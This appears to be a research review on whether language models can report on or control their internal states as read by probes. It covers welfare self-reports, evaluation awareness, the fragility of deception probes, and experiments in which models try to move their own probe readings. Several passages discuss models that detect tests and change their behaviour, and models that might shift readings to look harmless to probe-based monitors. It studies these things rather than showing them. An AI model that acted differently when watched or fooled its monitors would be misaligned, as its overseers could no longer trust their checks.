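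In the current version, the corresponding links in LLaMA 8B are 0.07 and 0.11, and none of the four in LLaMA 3B is distinguishable from zero. The two versions report different statistics, since the earlier version's main figures pool all the turns and the current version removes the drift. But drift can't explain the whole difference, because the earlier version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn alone, whereas the current version's correlations at a fixed turn average only 0.08 to 0.13 across all the models. The set of conversations also changed, and it isn't clear how much of the difference this explains.

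The argument from steering changed because the current version of the paper separates the period before the question from the period after it. The earlier version didn't separate them, and it presented the change in ratings under steering as evidence of privileged access (information a model has about its own internals that an outside observer couldn't recover). In the same model, most of the effect comes from steering after the question. Neither the correlation nor the successful steering test showed that the rating described the model's state before the question, although together they had looked like good evidence of introspection.

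### What this means for welfare assessments

Some developers now compare a model's self-reports with probe readings when they assess its welfare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which it reports its tests of the model, includes both self-reports and emotion probes. According to *Section 5*, a third-party summary of the card's welfare assessment, Anthropic took a correlation between the model's expressed preferences and its internal emotion representations as a sign that the self-reports were reliable.

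In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same new model. The commentary *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* describes a welfare assessment that again included both interviews and emotion probes. Martorell and Bianchi's results show why agreement between the two can be hard to interpret. In the open models they studied, ratings correlated modestly with the reading after the question even when they correlated almost not at all with the reading before it. So a moderate correlation with readings taken after a question is about what we would expect if the ratings reflected little of the model's state during its ordinary work.

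Whether this matters depends on what the assessment is for. If Anthropic wants to know how the model represents its circumstances while someone is asking about them, it should use the reading taken after the question. If it wants to know how the model fares during a long coding task, it should run the probes during the task and ask the rating question in a copy of the conversation. It should also ask a neutral question, such as one about length, to show how much the readings change when a question has nothing to do with welfare.

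A correlation between a rating and the matching probe also doesn't show that the model is reporting that particular state. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, the probe for the concept in the question had the strongest correlation with the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and about 8 would be expected by chance. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user, at 0.27 to 0.38. Some of what looks like self-report may be a general impression of how the conversation is going.

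The wording of an interview can also change the probe readings. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that emotion probes in Mythos 5 showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when a question opened by introducing the speaker as an interviewer from Anthropic's Model Welfare team. The introduction may have acted as what Orne called a demand characteristic, a cue to what the experimenter expects. Or it may only have made the text friendlier, which emotion directions also pick up. In either case, the introduction could shift the model's answer and its probe readings in the same direction, so agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

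### Models that recognise a test

A welfare team that introduces itself tells the model it is being assessed, but models can also work this out without being told. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that some reasoning models appear to detect evaluations and change their behaviour. The researchers could also read this awareness with a probe and steer it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that language models often recognise evaluations.

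This resembles classic reactivity in people more than displacement by a rating question does, because the model responds to being tested. It is also harder to detect with the design described above. A model that treats the whole conversation as a test may behave differently from the first turn onward, which would affect the readings after both a rating question and an ordinary message, so the difference between them could look normal.

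Asking a model whether it suspects a test may itself raise the suspicion. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview instead describes measuring evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour on the same test with and without the suspected awareness. This comparison relies on having found the right representations, and inhibiting them may also affect other behaviour.

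## When a reading moves, has the state changed or has the probe failed?

Showing a model its score also changes the prompt, and probe readings can shift when the prompt changes even if the property they are meant to measure stays the same. A rating question moved readings by about three standard deviations, but it is unclear whether the models' states moved too. If a reading rises from 40 to 54 after a model sees its score, the state could have changed, or only the relationship between the state and the reading.

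### What each explanation predicts

In the three-number example, the reading rose to 54 because the first activation went from 2 to 3. Suppose a second probe uses only the third activation, which also separates the two kinds of sentence (it averages 4 on positive ones and −4 on negative ones). This probe gives −2 both before and after the score appears. If the sentence's representation had become more positive, we would expect both readings to rise, so the disagreement counts against a change of state, but not decisively, because sentiment may be spread over several activations, only some of which changed. Agreement between probes is also weak evidence if they were built from the same examples, since they can share a flaw.

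A change of state should affect behaviour too. For example, the model might pick the sentence more often when asked which of two is more cheerful. If only the probe has failed, these choices should not change. But the added text could also influence the choices for reasons unrelated to the state.

Steering tests whether the direction still has the same effect in the new context. If adding it makes the model's next sentence more cheerful both with and without a displayed score, the direction is probably still connected to positivity. If the effect disappears or reverses when the score is displayed, the old interpretation of the reading no longer holds.

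### The same questions in a shorter prompt

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, measured how much changing the prompt can degrade a probe. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions and fitted probes to predict the correct option from the activations just before the answer. They then cut the prompt to the question, the options and the word "Answer:", and applied the same probes without refitting.

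They measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards. Researchers often multiply AUROC by 100 and report it in points.

Under the shorter prompt, the probes fell by 11.1 points on average, from about 93 to 82. Shortening the prompt can't change which option is correct, but it could make the models represent the correct option less clearly. One comparison suggests that this was not the main problem. Bakker and Louizos also built probes that describe an example by how its activations compare with those of several hundred reference examples, which lets a probe fitted on one model work on another. These transferred probes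 averaged about 90 under the original prompt and changed by only 1.1 points under the shorter one. That made them more accurate under the shorter prompt than the probes fitted on the model itself, so the models must still have represented much of the information.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that a model's own probes rely partly on features specific to one model and one style of prompt. They call this tentative because they tested only a few prompt changes. How much a probe loses also depends on what it predicts. Probes for the option the model itself would choose mostly lost no more than a few points.

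### The prompt used to fit the probe

A probe also depends on the prompts its builder chose. Researchers usually build probes for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that look like ordinary use, but the method has no rule for choosing the announcement. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text in each.

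The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions fitted to the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions fitted to different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749. If something moves a model's activations one unit along one of these directions, the reading along a direction from a different pair would typically move by only about 0.37 units, although both probes are meant to measure evaluation awareness.

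The framing of ordinary use can reverse a conclusion about model size. When Noël changed only that framing in tests of four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and how well the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in how well the probe separated the prompts. Two other model families showed the same general pattern with different magnitudes. Noël's result concerns the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

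Deception probes have the same weakness. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted 2,000 of them, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts in the fitting data, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in accuracy in Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% in Llama-3.3-70B, and no other factor explained more than 6%. On a set of cases where the model was pressured to lie about facts it knew, fitting with the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. Fitting with instructions about lying under pressure gave 0.697, although they picked that pair in hindsight as the best for those cases.

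This complicates the test with a second probe, since two probes fitted under different wordings may disagree because they measure somewhat different things, even if both work. A shift that appears in probes fitted under many wordings is much more informative.

### How two labels come apart

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how two probes can pass the same accuracy check and then give opposite results. In the experiment, the system prompt sets a secret flag to 0 or 1, and a user asks for its value. The model should tell the truth if the user is an ally and give the other value if the user is a rival.

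Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true flag using only ally trials. On those trials, the true flag always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the fitting data can't show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

As an invented example, suppose one activation is 1 when the true flag is 1 and −1 when the flag is 0, and a second activation represents the prescribed answer in the same way. Probe A weights the first activation 0.6 and the second 0.4, and Probe B swaps those weights.

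| Trial | True flag | Prescribed answer | Score from Probe A | Score from Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

On ally trials, both probes are perfect and give identical scores. On rival trials, Probe A still gives the higher score when the true flag is 1, so its AUROC is 1. Probe B gives the higher score when the true flag is 0, so its AUROC is 0. A small change in the weights, which doesn't affect scores on the fitting data, has turned a perfect truth probe into a perfectly reversed one. If we instead score Probe B on how well it predicts the prescribed answer, its AUROC is 1. For any probe, the AUROCs for the true flag and the prescribed answer add up to 1 on rival trials.

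In the real experiment, Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 trials for each. Jayabahu fitted one probe on the ally trials of a reference wording and kept it frozen for the other 14, and also refitted a probe on the ally trials of each wording. The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000.

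The gap was largest under one wording, where the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both probes read the same activations, so the difference between them can't come from the model. Someone who had only refitted the probe might have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth. The amount of lying doesn't explain the low score either, since under another wording the model lied equally often (about 80% of the time) and the refitted probe scored 0.998. Jayabahu didn't identify which features the two probes relied on, so the toy weights only illustrate how such a gap can arise.

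One remedy is to fit the probe on both kinds of trial, so that the labels disagree in the fitting data. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.015 on rival trials, and one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, and it may just be reading a copy of the flag from the prompt. Still, the true flag could be decoded from activations where the first probe seemed to show the reverse.

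A sentiment probe fitted only on sentences without scores has a similar gap, because its fitting data has no examples that separate positivity from the effects of displaying a score. Its builder could close the gap by adding positive and negative sentences that follow both high and low scores.

Freezing the probe isn't always better. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the flag from the lengths of two queues and a rule. A frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on this version, while a refitted one reached 1.000, though on a somewhat different set of trials. Refitting tests whether the information is still there, even if the old direction that the frozen probe relies on no longer works.

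### When behaviour changes with the reading

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of wrong answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

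The reading and the behaviour both reversed, as they would if the state had changed. But it is hard to believe that the model now represented sound as travelling through empty space. The probe may instead have tracked which answer the situation called for, the same confusion as in Jayabahu's game. So Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe with opposite-day examples included.

Even this more robust probe reversed on some questions. After the researchers replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, the probe scored answers they had labelled false, such as a claim to have subjective experiences, as more factual than answers they had labelled true. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. On general questions the readings barely changed and accuracy was still 95.0%, so the probe hadn't simply stopped working in long conversations.

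The change was probably in how the model represented these claims within its current role. When two copies of a model argued with each other, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction can have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation, so a steering test at the start doesn't validate readings taken later.

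A direction can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed the direction separating true from false completions in four models, with and without a passage of context. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in the middle layers, but never identical. Steering along them reliably flipped the models' outputs, but the angle between them didn't consistently track how much the context changed the probabilities of answering "True" or "False". In the two smaller models, random text generally rotated the final-layer direction more than relevant text did, so even a meaningless score in the context could plausibly shift a probe's direction.

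### What would justify saying that the state moved

Several results that look like evidence of a changed state have other explanations.

| Result | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The reading moves when a score appears | Added text can shift a probe without changing the state |
| Two probes fitted on the same examples both move | They can share the same flaw |
| A refitted probe gives a new result | Refitting may have produced a probe for a different label |
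| A frozen probe fails but a refitted one works | The information is still there, and the old direction no longer reads it properly |
| The reading and the behaviour change together | Both may reflect an instruction, as on opposite day |
| Steering worked before the score appeared | The same direction may have a different effect afterwards |

A good case for a changed state combines four findings:

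1. A frozen probe moves, and its fitting data included displayed scores that were unrelated to the property being measured.
2. Probes fitted under different wordings move the same way, and by more than they do when the added text is irrelevant.
3. The model's behaviour changes as the state predicts, on a task that neither the instructions nor the displayed score mentions.
4. Steering the activations back by the amount they moved removes the change in behaviour, while equally large pushes in random directions don't.

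The first two findings together would justify saying that the model's representation changed, but the other two are needed to show that the change affects anything the model does. The consciousness conversation comes fairly close to having all four, with a probe fitted in two contexts, a matching change in behaviour and stable readings on unrelated questions, but it lacks the fourth finding. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer was already in the text, so they could not directly test whether the representations they measured had caused that answer.

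## Can a model that sees its own readings learn to move them?

Martorell and Bianchi's models never saw a probe score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed models a simplified form of their own readings and reported that the models could then, within limits, predict new readings and change them. If that is right, a model could change its readings to look harmless to developers who use probes to catch bad behaviour. Aoki and colleagues designed their score game because they thought a model could pass Li and colleagues' tests without access to its own activations.

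### Sentences with labels attached

Li and colleagues took 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a collection of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. Telling a crying baby that you love her is acceptable, for example, and telling her that you hate her isn't. They used half of the sentences to find directions in the activations and the other half in the experiment itself. Each sentence got its label as follows:

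1. The model processes the sentence as part of a conversation.
2. The software averages the activations at one layer over all the sentence's tokens, which gives a single list h.
3. It projects h onto the chosen direction w to get a reading, a = w · h.
4. The label is 1 if the reading is at or above the median for that direction, and 0 if it is below.

If the median is 0, the sentence that scored −0.4 in the three-number example and a sentence that scores −5 both get the label 0. A label therefore carries much less information than a score, though labels with eight levels gave similar results.

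The experimenters then combined up to 256 of these pairs, all labelled along the same direction, into one conversation. Each pair became an example with a neutral request ("Say something"), the sentence as the model's reply, and the label. In the instructions, the experimenters described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain" and asked the model to work out how it was calculated.

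One of the directions came from a morality probe, a logistic regression fitted at each layer to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. The others were principal components, which a standard statistical procedure finds without any information about morality. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If readings along a direction have a variance of 20, and the variances along all the components add up to 100, that direction explains 20% of the variance.

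Li and colleagues tested components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Most had little or no overlap with the morality probe, so they had no obvious meaning. They could therefore test whether a direction is easier to report or control when it means something, and whether the same is true when it explains more of the variance.

### Predicting a label and producing one

In the reporting task, the model reads a new sentence and outputs its label. In the explicit control task, the experimenters instruct the model to imitate label 1 or label 0, and it writes its own sentence. The implicit control task has the same instruction, but the experimenters fill in the model's reply with a sentence chosen at random. Because the model doesn't choose the words, the reading can change only if the model processes the same words differently. A model might react to the digit 1 itself, so the experimenters swap the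 two labels in half of the control sessions.

They measured control with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average reading when imitating 1 − average reading when imitating 0) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of the readings within each condition. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, then d = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If both sets of readings follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random reading from the first condition is higher than a random one from the second about 71% of the time. With d = 0.5 the figure is 64%, and with no effect it is 50%.

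The experiment covered seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's reports became more accurate with more examples. The model learned the morality probe's labels fastest and most accurately, and it reported early components better than late ones. It did much worse than a classifier that read the activations directly, so the activations contained information about the labels that the model didn't use in its reports.

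Control followed a similar pattern. The effects grew with the number of examples and were generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. They were largest for the morality probe, and larger for the first eight components than for later ones. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push the morality reading beyond the values that ordinary sentences produced. Implicit control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers, which suggests that much of the effect of explicit control came from the words the model chose.

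### How many directions can a model control?

A prompt aimed at one direction usually moved other directions too. To measure this, Li and colleagues defined control precision as the size of the effect on the target divided by the average size of the effect on the principal components. If a prompt moves its target by d = 0.6 and the average component by 0.2, its precision is 3. Average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 but below 1 for components 128 and 512, so prompts aimed at those last two moved the average component more than the target.

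Li and colleagues conclude that models have a "metacognitive space", a limited set of directions that they can report and control. They say only that the reportable part is much smaller than the full space of activations. They estimate that the controllable part has between 32 and 128 dimensions, because precision falls below 1 in that range. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so the controllable part would be at most about 3% of the total.

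The estimate is rough because the cut-off of 1 is a convention and Li and colleagues tested no components between 32 and 128. Since 600 sentences can yield at most 599 components, the 512th may mostly reflect quirks of the sample, and we couldn't conclude much from a model's failure to move it.

Another result makes it doubtful that the models were adjusting one particular direction. Prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. We would expect this if the models had picked up some general feature of the examples, such as kindness, and writing about kindness moved many directions at once.

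Li and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They say they use words such as "metacognition" without implying consciousness or human-like mechanisms, and they don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

### What would count as privileged access

The idea of privileged access explains why it matters whether ordinary learning from examples is enough to pass these tests. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, illustrate the idea with a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer, and the person correctly says that they have a fever. The person's own temperature caused the report, but anyone else looking at the thermometer could have said the same.

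Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test for introspection. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this definition to one that requires only an accurate report and a causal link between the state and the report.

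To apply the criterion, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than other models that saw only the request and the sentence.

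Aoki and colleagues adapted the idea into a definition for their own experiment. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

- An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity.
- The model can access it because its internal states encode it.

This definition limits the outsider to reading text. Song and colleagues let the outsider use any method that requires little enough computation, which could include a probe.

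Some experiments appear to find privileged access. In one described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on data about the first one's behaviour. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the first model might work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. It would then have privileged access without representing its own states as states. The paper therefore treats privileged access as necessary for introspection in the strong sense, but not sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the evidence shows privileged access to be possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

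### An outsider could pass the same tests

Aoki and colleagues object that Li and colleagues' control tasks don't require privileged access. In the examples, sentences about helping people tend to have one label and sentences about cheating tend to have the other. A person who had never heard of activations could notice this and, when asked to imitate the first label, write something about kindness. The morality reading would then be high because of what the sentence says. Aoki and colleagues call this the trivial mechanism and contrast it with a metacognitive one, in which the model uses information about the probe's direction to change its activations.

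The problem may remain in the implicit task, even though the experimenters choose the sentence. After reading the instruction, the model may already be planning a sentence about kindness. If its activations still reflect this plan while it processes the substituted words, the morality reading will rise even though the model has no information about the probe. Aoki and colleagues didn't look for such plans, so this remains a possible explanation.

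For a developer who relies on the probe, it may not matter which explanation is right, because in both cases the instruction and examples changed the probe's reading on words the model didn't choose. But if planning caused the change, the experiment gives no evidence that the model can monitor or target its own activations.

Singh and colleagues tested the same objection on the reporting task with two Llama models by randomly shuffling the moral labels before fitting the morality probe. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but it still gives every sentence a definite reading, so a model with access to its activations could in principle predict the labels. Accuracy dropped almost to what a model would get by always guessing the more common label. However, an arbitrary direction may also explain little of the variance, which Li and colleagues had already found makes reporting harder.

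The labels for the principal components could be predicted from the words alone, even though these components have no such obvious link to the text. Singh and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the vectors that represent a sentence's words before the first layer has processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels derived from the first component at least as well as the models did, and other components gave similar results. This doesn't prove that the models relied on the words, but it means their success isn't evidence of self-access.

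*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up to Li and colleagues' experiment, has the same problem. The prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The model then had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its activations favoured one answer over the other. It was right 42% to 54% of the time, while Singh and colleagues' classifiers, which saw only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time.

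The follow-up also included a causal test. When the researchers added a vector for the false answer to the activations, the model's predictions shifted as they would if it were monitoring its beliefs. But a model that based its predictions on the names might respond the same way, since the vector also changes how it represents one of the names.

### One sentence and fifty scores

Aoki and colleagues' score game removes the examples and the choice of words. An outsider who reads the one repeated sentence and the 50 scores can't tell which property the score measures. To raise the score deliberately, the model would have to find out how its activations relate to the score.

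Aoki and colleagues tested four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) at five layers each. The probes measured the sentiment, moral acceptability or truth of a sentence, with about 250 sentences for each property. For sentiment, they chose neutral sentences so that the reading could move in either direction.

The probes were trained on conversations in which the model repeated labelled sentences and saw random scores, so the displayed digits alone are less likely to skew their readings. But each probe learned from only 80 sentences, so the digits may still have affected it.

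Every sentence went through three sessions with different feedback. In the first, a higher reading gave a higher score. In the second, that score was subtracted from 100, so a lower reading gave a higher score. In the third, the scores were random. If the probability of positive sentiment is 0.40, the first session displays 40, the second 60, and the third a random number from 0 to 100. A model that can control the reading should raise it in the first session and lower it in the second. Random scores give the model nothing to learn, so the third session shows how much the reading changes through repetition alone.

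### Readings that rose whatever the feedback

On the sentiment data at the middle layer, the readings rose whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random, and the models also called the sentence positive more often. An experimenter who had run only the first condition would have seen the score rise after telling the model to maximise it, and could have mistaken this for control. Something about the long conversation may have changed how the models represented the sentence, but they did not successfully control their readings.

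The main test compared the final rounds of the first two kinds of session. Three properties, four models, five layers and two measures (the reading and the self-report) gave 120 comparisons. After a correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the direction that control would produce. The first three columns below are each out of 10, and the last is out of 30.

| Model | Sentiment | Morality | Truth | Total |
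|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and the larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one, so the ability didn't grow with model size here. Of the 45 significant results, 24 concern readings and 21 concern self-reports.

All the effects had a Cohen's d below 0.5. A comparison of about 250 pairs can detect very small differences, so a result can be statistically significant and still make little practical difference. For self-reports, which are percentages, Aoki and colleagues used a similar measure called Cohen's h:

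h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

Here p₁ and p₀ are the proportions of sentences that the model labels positive (or acceptable, or true) in the first two kinds of session. These effects were also below 0.5. Aoki and colleagues call them small, but an increase from 50% to 73% gives an h of 0.48, so some changes in the models' answers may have been noticeable.

Even the 45 significant results may overstate how much control the models had. A rising reading raises the displayed score in the first kind of session and lowers it in the second. A conversation full of rising scores contains good news, which alone might raise a sentiment reading. That increase would look like control, and it would most affect the sentiment data, which produced 24 of the 45 significant results.

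Aoki and colleagues tested only for differences in the direction that control would produce. In at least 11 of the 60 comparisons of readings in their full results, rewarding a property left its reading clearly lower than rewarding the opposite did (a test for that direction would have given p < 0.005 before correction). Six of the 11 came from Qwen3-32B. These results are hard to explain as control, but they could occur if high and low numbers simply affect the activations differently.

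A model could also cheat by changing the sentence. The models repeated it exactly in 93.7% of replies, so cheating was possible in the rest. But Qwen3-8B, which had more significant results than any other model, repeated it exactly at least 95% of the time on every dataset, so cheating is unlikely to explain most of the significant results.

The models still did badly even when they knew how the score was computed. Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment after telling the models that a trained probe computed the score from their internal activations, though not which property it measured. The number of significant results fell slightly, from 45 to 38, and no reading had an effect larger than d = 0.25.

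### What a failure can show

Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that success on their test would be strong evidence that a model can use privileged access to control its activations, but failure wouldn't show that it lacks the ability. They tested only three properties and four open models, and better or differently trained models might succeed. The abstract in the ICML listing says that the models "do not demonstrate control", while a later version says "reliable control". The later wording fits the 45 significant results better.

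The task is also harder than Li and colleagues' version. The model gets 50 numbers instead of up to 256 labelled sentences on a recognisable theme, and it must find one direction among thousands. To learn anything, it has to vary how it processes the sentence from round to round and identify which changes raise the score. People in decoded neurofeedback experiments have a similar task, but they train for hours or days. Li and colleagues note that this is long enough for lasting changes in the brain, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation.

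A more basic worry is that fixing the sentence might also fix the activations, leaving the model nothing to control. Aoki and colleagues reply that this would answer their question by showing that models can't control their representations independently of the text. That reply is incomplete, because a monitored model normally chooses its own words and could use information about its activations to plan them.

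Their other reply is better. Activations can change even when the text is fixed, because each token also draws on everything earlier in the conversation. In Li and colleagues' implicit task, instructions moved the readings of sentences that the experimenters had supplied. In Aoki and colleagues' own sessions, the readings drifted upwards while the sentence stayed the same. The readings could clearly move, although we don't know how far a model could move them deliberately. Baldelli and colleagues later fixed the sentence in every round and found that three of ten models moved their readings in the instructed direction, by at most about two points on a 100-point scale.

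## Is it self-access, the text or the instruction that moves the reading?

Two points is far less than Li and colleagues' models achieved when they chose their own words. Those models may only have worked out from the examples what to write about. But they may also have used information about their own activations to choose their sentences, an ability that an experiment with a fixed sentence would miss. Baldelli and colleagues separated these possibilities by having one model write the sentences and taking the score from another model's activations.

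### Three ways to move a score

Baldelli and colleagues consider three explanations for a reading that moves in the instructed direction:

- **Learning from the text:** the writer sees which sentences score well and writes more like them, which Aoki and colleagues called the trivial mechanism.
- **Inside information:** the model chooses its sentences using access to its own activations.
- **Changed processing:** the model processes a sentence differently, whoever wrote it.

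Baldelli and colleagues say the model controls its readings if inside information or changed processing explains the movement. They leave open whether such control would count as introspection.

### Forty-two readouts

Anyone can raise a sentiment score by writing cheerful sentences, so sentiment is a poor test of self-access. Baldelli and colleagues therefore designed most of their 42 readouts to have no obvious connection to a sentence's meaning.

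| Family | Number | What the readout measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, moral acceptability or truth |
| Principal component bands | 12 | A random direction among the components ranked 20 to 200, 200 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 3,000 by variance |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | A direction in the part of the activations that a separate language model can't reconstruct from the sentence's words |
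| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply or abruptly the activations change from one token to the next |

Most of these readings come from a layer either a third or two thirds of the way through the model. Outside the trajectory family, each readout uses a direction v:

reading = average over the sentence's tokens of cos(h − μ, v)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and μ is the average over 20,000 ordinary sentences. In the three-number example, v is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose μ is (0, 5, 0). Subtracting μ from the activations (2, 5, −2) leaves (2, 0, −2), which has a length of 2.83 and a projection onto v of −0.4. The cosine is −0.4 / 2.83 = −0.14. Baldelli and colleagues then converted each reading to their scale of points, on which a typical sentence scores about 50.

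The trajectory readouts treat the activations as a path with one step per token. One averages the angle between consecutive steps, and it is hard to imagine what a person would write to increase that angle on purpose. For the principal component bands, the researchers drew 100 random directions at a time and kept the two whose readings were hardest to predict from simple facts about a sentence, such as its length and probability. Like Aoki and colleagues, they trained the concept probes on activations from the game itself.

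### One model writes and another supplies the score

Each session ran for 20 turns and involved a writer and a subject, which could be the same model:

1. The instructions ask for a single sentence of 10 to 20 words and tell the writer to make the score as high, or as low, as possible. The opening sentence is the same for every writer.
2. The writer produces a sentence.
3. The software puts that sentence into the subject's copy of the conversation, as if the subject had written it, and computes a reading from the subject's activations.
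4. The writer sees the reading as a line such as "Score: 61" and writes the next sentence.

The test used five open models: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each wrote for itself and for the other four, which gives 25 writer-subject pairs. An outside writer can learn from the text but has no inside information about the subject model. So if inside information helps, a model should move its own readings further than an equally skilled outsider can.

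The start of one session shows how hard the scores are to guess. Qwen3.5-27B was writing for itself and trying to raise a readout from a principal component band. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. The model then wrote about an ancient library full of secrets and scored 78. Its next sentence, about a mysterious artifact that whispered ancient secrets, scored only 21.

### The control effect and the objective difference

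Readings can change just because a conversation grows longer. For each session with real scores, Baldelli and colleagues therefore ran at least one control session in which the displayed scores were random numbers from 0 to 100. They defined the control effect at a given turn as follows:

control effect = average over readouts and sentences of (reading with real scores − reading with random scores)

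Both kinds of session have the same instructions, so any effect of the instructions alone cancels out. The control effect is always zero at the first turn because no score has appeared yet.

Suppose the averages at turn 20 are as follows.

| Instruction | Reading with real scores | Reading with random scores | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 57 | 53 | +4 |
| Minimise | 50 | 52 | −2 |

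Both effects are in the instructed direction. The objective difference combines them:

objective difference = control effect when maximising − control effect when minimising = 4 − (−2) = 6

A positive control effect under the instruction to maximise would not be enough, because real scores might raise the readings regardless of the instruction. If the control effect were +3 under both instructions, the objective difference would be 3 − 3 = 0. In the later experiment with fixed sentences, real scores did shift the readings of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in the same direction under both instructions.

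### The diagonal excess

In a grid with writers as rows and subjects as columns, the pairs in which a model writes for itself lie on the diagonal. To find out whether these pairs do unusually well, Baldelli and colleagues first used the 20 pairs of different models to predict how well each model should do on itself:

predicted effect = m + a + b

diagonal excess = the model's actual effect on itself − predicted effect

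An effect is positive when the reading moves in the instructed direction. The average effect over the 20 pairs is m. The writer's skill, a, is how much better or worse than average it is at moving readings in that direction, and the subject's susceptibility, b, is how much more or less than average its readings move.

Suppose m is 6 points. Model A's writing moves readings 8 points more than average, but its own readings move 2 points less than average when others write. The predicted effect of A on itself is 6 + 8 − 2 = 12 points. If A moves its own readings by 17 points, the diagonal excess is 5, which would be evidence of inside information. A shift of 12 would mean that access to its own activations gave it no advantage. Where the prediction is negative, Baldelli and colleagues replace it with zero, so a model that moves nothing can't appear to have an advantage.

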